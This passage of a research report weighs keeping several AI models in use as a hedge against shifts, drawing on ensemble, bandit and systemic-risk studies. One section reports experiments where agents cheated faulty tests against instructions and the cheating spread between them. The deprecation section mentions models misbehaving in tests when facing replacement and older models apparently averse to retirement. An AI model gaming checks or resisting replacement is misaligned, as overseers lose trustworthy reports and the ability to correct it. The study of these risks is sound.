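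This means that minority models can't be expected to justify their weight in calm years by handling the questions that suit them. It does not refute the case for a minimum weight, because after a lasting shift society needs to learn only which model is better overall, and it can learn that from average losses even if it can't from single questions.

Majority votes were less accurate on average than the best model in the group, because weak models outvoted strong ones. Across all 455 groups of three that the 15 models could form, the average gap was 10 percentage points on the hard test and 2 points on the easier mix. But when the members were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one.

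Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how little extra models may add to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters who would provide the same information:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

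If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more models could not make the panel worth more than 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges of product data: 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Correlations vary by task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations from about 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on everyday calculations.

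Forecasting gives better support for keeping a model that is not the best. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, averaged forecasts from five models on 113 questions about world events in 2025. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best team took two from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but replacing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored the teams, so the ranking is more reliable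 than the sizes of the differences.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to find models that fail on different questions before the right answers are known. They measure how well two models' responses compress together, adjusting for length and for how often each character occurs. If the texts share a lot of structure, a compressed file of both is much smaller than the two compressed separately. Across 38 models, pairs whose open-ended responses differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once they held structure constant. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen for structural differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong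 answers than equally capable groups.

### Human crowds differ more than model crowds

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked models to judge whether news headlines were real or altered, a task that people had done in an earlier study. They measured the overlap in errors with the Q-statistic, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for the greatest possible overlap. It averaged 0.39 for groups of people and 0.86 for groups of models. Majority voting raised human accuracy by 6.1 points, from 55% to 61.1%, and model accuracy by 4.2 points, from 61% to 65.2%. Groups that combined people with the strongest models did better than those models alone.

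Kohli's data show a similar pattern. On three datasets, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, while the models had between 2.2 and 2.5. The comparison favours people because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, Spiro cites earlier research with values of 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 is partly an effect of how error was measured, as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who gave 50% to almost every question would have an error correlation near 1 without sharing any bias. The difference in accuracy is easier to interpret. The human community's average squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was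 0.161, although the models saw only each question's title and background.

All three models are old, and newer ones forecast much better. But if a society's models share a weakness, keeping some human advisers may protect the society more than adding a sixth model would.

### Shared weaknesses and hard questions look alike

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data of Kim and colleagues with a method from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Once difficulty was accounted for, much of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

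However, the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers, so a weakness they all share makes a question appear harder. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent of one another. A correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that the Helm data are not enough to determine whether its models are a monoculture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models formed clusters that matched their origins better than their skills, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture.

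Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty as disagreement among human annotators. Difficulty then explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent voters, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But the questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so this result isn't conclusive either.

The dispute has little effect on what a hedge is worth today, because β is the count of questions that no model answered correctly, whatever the reason. The reason does matter for lowering β, because training models on more varied data could remove a shared weakness but would do less for questions that are simply hard.

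### Benchmarks show little about failure after a shift

A hedge is meant for conditions unlike those of the past, but nearly all of these tests use ordinary benchmark questions. Models that make different mistakes on those questions may still fail on the same questions when conditions change.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how this can happen even to accurate models. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, and five models learn from the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include no case of that type. If nothing else in the data gives a clue, all five models may then get such cases wrong, and training more models on the same data does not help. The chance that no model sees such a case would fall to 0.7% if each had its own 1,000 independent examples, or if all five shared one set of 5,000. The risk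 therefore depends on how much of the world the data cover in total, and five separate datasets from the same calm decade would still contain no examples of inflation.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors of image models with those of people as images become more distorted. Convolutional networks, an older design, had close to zero overlap with human errors on images with random noise or without fine detail. Models that handle both images and text had very high overlap with people on images without fine detail. Overlap thus depends on the type of change, so a low error correlation on normal data is weak evidence that two models will fail on different questions when conditions change. Finding out whether B is a hedge against inflation would require testing A and B on data from inflationary periods.

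### Models that see one another's work

The benchmarks also test each model separately, but AI agents increasingly read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

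Such contagion could greatly increase the co-failure rate. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat in about one case in 42,000. If one agent went first and the other three saw its accepted code, the 94% figure implies that all four would cheat in about 6% of cases.

Catching cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where no label showed whether code had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%.

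The networks consisted of copies of one model, so they do not show that cheating spreads between different models. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks. Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A minority model like that could remain a useful check on the leader, but a more suggestible one might copy the leader's mistakes. It is safer to have a minority model meant as a hedge answer before it sees what the leader did.

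## Using, testing and funding a model as different kinds of weight

A minority model that answers before it sees the leader's work does not need anyone to act on its answer. So far a model's weight has meant the share of real decisions it makes, but a society can also hold on to a model in other ways, which do different jobs:

| Kind of weight | In the pension example | Causes worse decisions in calm years | Shows how well B does now |
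|---|---|---|---|
| Use | B advises 2% of households | Yes | Yes, if someone collects the results |
| Testing | B gets the same questions as A, and nobody follows its advice | No | Yes, if someone can score the advice |
| Storage | B's developer keeps the files needed to run it | No | No |
| Development | B's developer gets money to build a better version | No | No |

Of the three kinds of weight, only using a model causes the premium, the extra loss per round from relying on worse models. If testing hedged against misspecification as well as use does, nobody would have to follow model B while its advice is worse. Whether testing can do this depends mostly on what a society observes about the models it does not use.

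### When every model can be scored

Hedge and fixed share need every model's loss in every round, whether or not anyone used the model. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give the example of an investor who puts everything into one stock each day and still sees how all the others did. Pension advice is similar, because anyone who writes down B's recommended portfolio today can later work out from market prices what it would have earned.

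A society with such records could use them to calculate fixed-share weights and let everyone use whichever model has the larger weight. In the earlier two-model example, where A and B swap their losses of 0.2 and 0.4 per round after 1,000 rounds, B's weight overtakes A's weight 152 rounds after the swap. Everyone uses A until then, so the society loses almost nothing extra before the swap and about 30 after it. When the weights also decided how many people used each model, the total extra loss was 46.

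Testing does better than use here partly because the losses are constant. If losses were noisy, a society that moved everyone at once might soon have to move them back, and an attacker could exploit such a predictable rule. Still, if someone can score every model, a society can notice that B has overtaken A even if no household uses B.

### When only the model in use can be scored

Online advertising is a standard example of bandit feedback. A website finds out whether a visitor clicks on the advertisement it shows, but never whether they would have clicked on a different one. Alon and colleagues worked out how fast regret must grow in the worst case, even for the best algorithm, under different kinds of feedback:

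| What the society observes | Growth of regret | Five models, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every model's loss | √(T ln d) | 40 |
| The loss of the model it uses | √(dT) | 71 |
| Nothing, except in rounds it gives up to a test of all models | (ln d)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 117 |
| Never anything about one of the models | T | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it compares the cases only roughly. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) adds that worst-case rates like these can be too pessimistic when losses vary at random in a favourable way. But even a small gap in what a society sees can make regret grow much faster. If it sees every model's loss in every round, except that B's loss stays hidden whenever it uses A or B, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

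Bandit feedback does more damage when the best model changes. Algorithms make up for the losses they miss by dividing each loss they see by the chance of seeing it. If B has 2.5% of the weight, a loss of 0.4 counts as 16 in rounds when the society uses B and as zero in all others. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy, and the noise gets worse as B's weight shrinks. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) gives the guarantee for a version of fixed share that works this way. With five models, 1,000 rounds and one shift, it allows a regret of 621, compared with 94 when every loss is visible.

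### A society that rarely tries B will miss some changes

Garivier and Moulines also proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem. Take any policy, and suppose that conditions never change, so that every use of the worse model adds to regret. Then divide the same rounds into equal periods and choose one of them at random, in which the worse model becomes the best. A policy that rarely uses this model gets only a few results from it during that period. A few good results could easily be luck, so the policy carries on much as before. With periods of a suitable length, the theorem says that

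regret with the hidden change ≥ C × T ÷ (regret without it)

where C depends on the gaps between the models and on how much the worse model's results change. The formula covers policies that use the worse model a moderate number of times, but one consequence holds for every policy: at least one of the two regrets must be √(C × T) or more.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose it takes 50 results from B to be confident that it has overtaken A, and that using the worse model always adds a loss of 0.2:

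| Share of rounds in which the society tries B | Loss from trying B over 10,000 calm rounds | Rounds needed to notice a change | Loss before noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5,000 | 990 |
| 7% | 140 | 714 | 133 |
| 25% | 500 | 200 | 30 |

With full information, making the minimum weight ten times smaller added only 23 to the upper bound on the loss from a shift. When B can be scored only by using it, the same reduction makes the shift take ten times as long to notice. A tiny minimum weight therefore provides most of the protection only if B can be scored without being used.

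Algorithms built for stable conditions are especially slow to adapt. One of them, UCB-1, picks the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less. Garivier and Moulines simulated it for 10,000 rounds. Option 1 always gave a reward 50% of the time. Option 3 gave one 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it gave one 90% of the time. UCB-1 switched to option 3 quickly because it had rarely tried that option before, but took a very long time to switch back after option 3 got worse. An average built on 2,000 results at 90% needs about 8,000 more at 40% to fall to 50%. Versions of UCB-1 that discounted old results, or ignored them after a while, recovered much sooner.

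The theorem assumes one decision per round, but a country makes millions. Suppose 0.01% of fifty million households, or 5,000, follow B. If their results are independent and each is either good or bad, one round is enough to estimate B's failure rate with a standard error below one percentage point. For tasks such as coding or translation, a very small share of real use may therefore be nearly as informative as a test. With pensions, all 5,000 households face the same market, so one year of their results is little more informative than one household's. In either case, someone must collect the results and check that B's users are similar to A's.

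### Paying for each observation

Suppose a society can learn about its models only by using whole rounds for tests, each of which loses 1. After n tests, its estimates are typically off by about 1/√n, so relying on them for T rounds loses about T/√n. The total loss, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3). The total then also grows as T^(2/3), which explains the growth rate in the table of feedback types.

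*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), by Yevgeny Seldin and co-authors, analyses a more flexible arrangement. The society can observe as many models as it likes in each round, including ones it does not use, but pays c for each observation. In a later treatment of the same problem, *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), the prices may differ between models and change from round to round. With one fixed price, Seldin and co-authors' algorithm keeps regret, including the payments, to the order of

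(c d ln d)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T ln d)

Only the second term remains if observations add nothing to the loss. For five models and 1,000 rounds, it is about 40, again ignoring constants. The first term is about 93 if each observation adds 0.1 to the loss, and about 20 if each adds 0.001. The two terms are equal at about 0.008 per observation. If testing a model for one round adds less than that, a society can do almost as well as one that observes every model with no added loss. However, reducing the added loss per observation a thousandfold reduces the first term only tenfold.

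The same paper considers a society that can consult only M of its d models in each round. Regret then grows like √((d/M) × T ln d), so consulting two of the five models instead of one lowers it by about 30%.

Even very rare tests are valuable if conditions never change. Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018) studied a bandit problem in which one extra observation arrives for free in a fraction ε of rounds. Regret then stops growing, however small ε is. Its limit is proportional to ln(1/ε), so making the free tests a hundred times rarer, from one round in ten to one in 1,000, only triples it. This result does not hold when conditions change. If it takes 50 results from B to notice a shift, and B is tested once every 1,000 rounds, the society needs about 50,000 rounds to notice it.

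### Which tasks allow testing without use

Testing works best when the outcome does not depend on whose advice people follow. Markets move in much the same way whichever adviser one household listens to. The choice of adviser also doesn't change the weather, or the diagnosis that doctors later establish for a scan.

Lending models are harder to test. A bank that uses A learns whether the people A accepted repaid. If B would have lent to someone A refused, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. Alon and colleagues describe the opposite gap in a classic problem called apple tasting, where an inspector tastes every apple he throws away but learns nothing about the ones he sends to market. To compare A and B fairly, the bank would have to lend to some applicants A rejects, so the test would involve real use. Medical treatment has the same problem, because a patient's response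 to one treatment doesn't show what another would have done.

Conversations fall somewhere in between, because a tester can give B the messages people sent to A, but each person's next message would have depended on B's answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses past conversations to estimate how a new model will behave. Its analysis covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and excludes conversations with attached files. It treats work by AI agents as especially challenging because agents change files, accounts and websites, which the test must also simulate.

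Testers can also simulate the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents in which one AI system plays the customer and another imitates the company's tools. The simulated conversations were closer to real ones than a comparison set of off-topic conversations was, but the simulated customers wrote much more than real ones and took more turns. A model that does well with them may therefore do worse with impatient real customers. Any fault in the measure also affects the test results, as it did when OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

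A society can also score an unused model later if someone has kept the model, the cases and their outcomes. If A's pension advice began to fail, an analyst could run B on the last two years of cases within days. Storing B and keeping good records can therefore replace continuous testing when outcomes do not depend on the advice. The comparison is fair only if neither model had access to information about what happened in those two years, which is a reason to test versions trained before that period.

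### Separate groups of users explore more

When people can learn how good a model is only by using it, someone has to use the models that look worse, and few people want to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines whether dividing users into groups solves this problem even if no one explores on purpose. In the paper's model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with fixed but unknown success rates. Everyone is greedy, choosing the option with the better average in the results they can see. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, users are split into k groups, and each person sees only their own group's results. Both start with the same few trials of each option.

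The society succeeds if someone who could see every group's final results would pick the better option. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, with success rates drawn at random, monoculture failed more often than polyculture for every number of starting trials tested, and more groups meant fewer failures.

They prove that monoculture is more likely to fail than polyculture whenever the number of rounds is large enough. Greedy users eventually stop switching. Let p be the chance that a group settles on the worse option, given the starting trials. Monoculture has only one group, so it fails with probability p. If separate groups settle on different options, the combined record keeps growing for both and eventually shows which is better. If they all settle on the better option, the combined record also favors it. So polyculture with k groups fails only if every group settles on the worse option, which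 has probability p^k. With p = 20% and five groups, that is about 0.03%.

However, the groups can lose their independence if they share starting evidence. Suppose they all start with the same single trial of each option, and the better option fails its trial. Its average is then zero, and the other option's average can never be lower. Since Hedden and Raghavan's users choose the worse option in a tie, no group ever tries the better one again. If the better option succeeds 70% of the time, this happens in 30% of cases, however many groups there are. A public benchmark that everybody consults before choosing an AI model is an example of such shared evidence.

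The result is also about what a society could know, not how well its members do. A group that settles on the worse option keeps losing, and its losses help others only if someone combines the records. Success rates in the model also never change. If they did, anyone comparing groups that had settled on different options would see the change at once. But with five groups and p = 20%, there is a one-in-three chance that all of them settle on the better option, and then nobody would notice the other one improving.

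Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but give several reasons to discount it. Large platforms such as Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment by showing results they rate lower. Users who want different things, or who sometimes ignore a recommendation, explore without intending to. A small group of people who like taking risks can generate enough information for everyone, even though cautious users add none.

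Their last reply is about hiring, their main subject. Two firms cannot hire the same candidate, so most firms have to try someone further down the list even if they all rank candidates identically. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate rankings still did better than a shared one, though a shared ranking that combined all the firms' initial information produced even better total results. Millions of people can use the same AI model at once, so sharing a ranking would not force any of them to try another model. The theorem therefore fits the choice of an AI model better than it fits hiring. How much the theorem matters for that choice depends on how many people already try other models for their own reasons.

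### Models that disappear when too few people use them

Testing and storage both depend on B continuing to exist. *Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) studies pools of experts that can only shrink. It compares the learner with the best ranking of experts in hindsight, where following a ranking means always using the highest-placed expert still available. If experts disappear on m occasions and the learner does not know the order in which they will go, the unavoidable regret grows like √(mT ln d). Restarting Hedge with equal weights after each disappearance achieves this rate. If the learner knows the order, regret grows like √(mT).

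For five models, knowing the order improves the rate by a factor of only about 1.3. That probably understates the value of advance notice, because in the theory everyone can move to a new model instantly, whereas most developers in Kim's study moved too late.

In this theory, whether an expert disappears also doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it. But B's developer might close if it has too few customers. Suppose it closes when B's share of decisions falls below 1%. In the two-model example, fixed share with α = 0.001 leaves B with 2.5% of decisions, so B survives. The excess loss in the 1,000 rounds after the swap is then 35. With α = 0.0001, B's share falls to 0.25% and B closes. The excess loss after the swap is then 200 instead of the 54 calculated earlier, because the society can no longer switch to B. A minimum weight gives no protection if it is too small to keep a model running,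 unless someone else pays to do so.

### What Anthropic keeps when it retires a model

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the files that define each model it has released to the public or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Developers also call the numbers in these files "weights". The company gave four reasons: some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might have interests of their own. It did not mention that an old model might one day do better than its successor.

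A company can store a model without letting customers use it. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 active models, three due to be retired and six already retired. Requests to the retired models fail. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it sets no date. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and the earliest retirement date for its newest models is a year after their release. With monthly rounds, a year allows only 12 rounds, while fixed share needed 152 in the two-model example. A customer may therefore lose an older Claude model long before a shift shows in the results.

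Claude Opus 3 is the one exception so far. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers were attached to the model, but makes no promise to treat other models the same way. The case shows that a developer can keep a retired model running when it wants to.

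In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to retiring models because many older Claude models appear strongly averse to it. This aversion would be a reason to keep old models in service even if they were useless as a hedge.

The stored files have some value as a hedge, because nobody could run these models again without them. But Anthropic alone decides whether to restart a model, and its promise to keep the files is only certain to last as long as the company does. A government order like the one in June could also keep a restored model offline. Storage would be more reliable if an independent body held a copy and rehearsed restoring it to service.

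### Models that improve only with investment

An old model kept in storage doesn't improve, while its competitors do. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) distinguishes *restless* options, which change over time whether or not anyone chooses them, from *rested* options, which change only when chosen. An AI pension adviser is restless to the extent that changing markets affect its performance, and rested to the extent that its developer uses money and feedback from users to improve it. If model B is mostly rested, moving all users to model A is part of the reason B stays worse.

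Tests cannot settle how much B would improve, because they measure only how good it is today. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) examines options whose rewards rise the more often someone chooses them. For any algorithm choosing among k options, there is a case in which the best possible reward is larger than the algorithm's by a factor of order √k. Leaving out constants, that is about 2.2 for five options and 7 for fifty. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives the example of developing new technologies, which funding can make more efficient, though some can improve further than others. The best possible guarantee in this setting is much weaker than Hedge's, since even the best algorithm may get only a fraction of the possible reward.

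Suppose, for example, that a society has 1,000 units to invest in five models, each model shows no improvement until it has received 400, and only one of them will then become very good. An equal split gives each model 200, so none improves. Splitting the money between two models gets both past 400, with a 40% chance that the very good one is among them. The problem is easier when returns diminish from the start, because each unit invested in a model then adds no more than the previous one did.

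A minimum weight spreads a little use over every model. This is a reasonable way to learn how good the models are now, but a poor way to develop them. A society that wants a serious competitor to A in ten years would probably do better to fund one or two of the other four models properly than to give each of them a small share of the market.

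## Losses that cannot be undone or that strike everyone at once

The comparisons between models so far add up losses over many rounds, so later good rounds can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable when pension advice is slightly worse for a few years, but less so when a mistake wipes out people's savings. A simple sum also does not account for whether a mistake hits one household or all of them at once.

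### Regret bounds assume that another round always comes

The bounds for Hedge and fixed share assume that losses add up across rounds, that no single loss exceeds 1, and that the next round takes place whatever happened in this one.

Suppose pension model C can move households' money without asking. Its loss is 0.1 in every round except round 10, when it sends all the savings to a fraudster and receives the maximum loss of 1. Over 1,000 rounds, C's losses total 100.9, while those of a model that loses 0.2 in every round total 200. C looks about twice as good on average, but the households have nothing left to invest after round 10.

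Counting the theft as a larger loss does not help. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, the regret bounds also grow 1,000-fold, so the bound of 28 for five models over 1,000 rounds becomes 28,000. That bound still allows regret equivalent to 28 thefts, when even one is too many for the households.

Irreversible mistakes are more likely when AI systems act for people than when they only advise them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and completed payments as actions that an AI agent may be unable to reverse. Taking one of these actions early can also limit the agent's ability to correct later mistakes.

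*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some theories avoid the difficulty by comparing the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. A learner in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining options are equally bad. Hedge's regret has a similar flaw because it scores all models on the rounds society actually faced, including those after a disaster that following another model would have prevented.

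### Asking for help before acting

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the payoffs from each round instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner may ask a mentor what to do, but must ask less and less often over time.

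They first prove that this is impossible in general. Any learner that asks the mentor for advice in a shrinking share of rounds can face a situation in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. In the proof, the possible cases fall into many groups, and advice about one group gives no information about the others.

For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 groups of cases. The learner asks about 1,000 groups and guesses in the rest, where it is wrong half the time. A wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe in each round is about one in 89,000, but the chance of getting through all million rounds without one is about one in 77,000.

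Learning becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if advice for one case is nearly as good for similar cases. The algorithm uses a version of Hedge to choose an action. If the case is too different from every earlier case in which the mentor took that action, it asks the mentor for help. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. As the number of rounds grows, both the total extra chance of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

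But the improvement can be very slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on questions to the mentor in a million rounds is roughly 100,000 if one number describes each case, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. Pension advice depends on far more than ten facts about a household, so the theorem gives better support for asking a mentor before unfamiliar actions than for expecting to need one only rarely.

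The 2025 paper extends the result to learners that also have to earn high rewards, in worlds where some actions permanently close off others. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a regret bound for a learner that can hand decisions to an adviser, but only for a finite number of possible worlds. According to Plaut and colleagues, that learner can eventually do as well as possible if the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

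Average loss therefore doesn't fully measure a minority model's value. Model B may give worse everyday advice than A but still be a useful adviser if it never makes a ruinous mistake. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. Its regret per round relative to the best mentor approaches zero, and its own decisions do not trigger any given simple kind of event until a mentor has done so. Nobody yet has a version that a computer could run.

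If no adviser is available, the learner can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) shows that a learner that always starts by experimenting can have infinite expected regret when losses are unlimited. A learner that acts only when the case is familiar enough to rule out catastrophe can do well, but not if every case is very unfamiliar. A major shift could make every case that unfamiliar, leaving even a cautious learner with no safe way to find out what works.

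A simple way to use a second model is to require its approval before any irreversible action. Suppose the first model, A, wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions and the second, B, wrongly approves 2%. If their errors were independent, only 0.02% of harmful actions would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, 0.52% would, so B's veto would cut the risk by about half instead of by 98%. B would also block some good actions, which a person would then have to review. But a veto has a clear advantage over a minimum weight, because it lets B prevent harm without making any decisions alone.

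### When harm grows faster than the share of users affected

A failure that hits everyone may do more than five times the harm of one that hits a fifth of users. Suppose bad advice makes households sell the same shares on the same day. The more households sell, the further the price falls and the more each loses. If each seller's loss is proportional to the number of sellers, their total loss is proportional to the square of that number.

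In a hypothetical comparison, either one model serves everyone or five models serve 20% each. Each model has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure that affects everyone causes 100 units of harm. If harm is proportional to the share of users affected, expected annual harm is 10 in both cases. If harm is proportional to the square of that share, expected annual harm is still 10 for the single model, but only 2.8 for five models that fail independently.

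Having five models raises the chance of at least one failure to 41%. But a single failure does a harm of only 4, and the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in 100,000.

If q is each model's chance of failure, d the number of models and ρ the correlation between any two models' failures, the expected square of the failing share is

q² + q(1 − q) × (1 + (d − 1)ρ)/d

Multiplying by 100 gives the last column below:

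| Arrangement | Harm proportional to share | Harm proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.4 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.8 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Five models, ρ = 1 | 10 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.4 is close to the average that Kohli measured among nine models, although errors on test questions may be a poor guide to failures of a whole system. This calculation needs only pairwise correlations because the harm depends on the square of the share. It would need more than that if serious harm occurred only when every model failed.

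These gains come from splitting users equally, and a small minimum weight provides very little of them. Suppose A serves 90% of users and four others serve 2.5% each. With independent failures, expected harm under the square rule is 8.3, not far below the 10 for a single model. A society that mainly fears simultaneous failure therefore needs a much more even split than one that only wants to recover quickly from a shift. But an even split also increases losses when conditions are stable. If A's loss is 0.2 per round and the others' is 0.4, splitting users equally adds 0.16 to society's loss in every stable round, compared with using A alone.

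### The regulator's dilemma

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines a conflict between what protects each bank and what protects the banking system. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they are likely to fail together, and several failures at once can do more damage than the same number spread over time.

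Suppose there are five banks and five assets, and each asset has an independent 10% chance of collapsing. A bank that holds only one asset fails if that asset collapses. A bank that holds an equal mix of all five survives one collapse but fails if two or more assets collapse.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | All banks hold the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 8.1% |
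| Chance that all five fail together | 1 in 100,000 | 8.1% |
| Expected harm, if proportional to the square | 2.8 | 8.1 |

The mix makes each bank slightly safer but the system much less safe. This result depends on how much the mix protects each bank. If a bank could survive two collapses, its chance of failure would fall to 0.9%, and the shared mix would be better for the system too.

Users of AI face the same problem if they all rely on one blend of models. A majority vote among five independent models, each wrong 10% of the time, is wrong 0.9% of the time. Giving everyone the majority answer would be better than splitting users among the five models, even though everyone would be wrong at once. But real models' errors overlap, and Kohli's panel was barely more accurate than its best member. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, splitting users gives an expected harm of 5.7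 under the square rule, so a shared vote is better only if it is wrong less than 5.7% of the time.

This complicates the earlier case for pooling, in which a household gained by dividing its savings among advisers. Each household may want the full mix, but society would be better off if different households used different mixes.

A shared router creates a less visible monoculture. Suppose it sends all bond questions to model A and all stock questions to model B. Each model might handle half of all questions, but every household gets its bond advice from A. The router can also fail. If five models serve equal numbers of users and fail independently, a shared router with a 2% chance of failing for everyone raises expected harm from 2.8 to 4.7. Even an unlimited number of models would only bring it down to 3.0, so once there are five models, a backup router would reduce harm more than adding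 any number of models.

### Shared suppliers in finance

A cloud provider used by all five models has the same effect as a shared router. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns in its foreword that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. The same issue includes a special feature by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*.

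Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports on an ECB feature, which finds that using the same technology could expose these firms to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. A country could therefore use several models for each task and still be vulnerable if one company supplies the leading model for every task. The feature calls for better data on the use of AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

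The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, had similarly warned that a few AI providers could become single points of failure. But it ranked the difficulty of monitoring AI systems as a more important problem.

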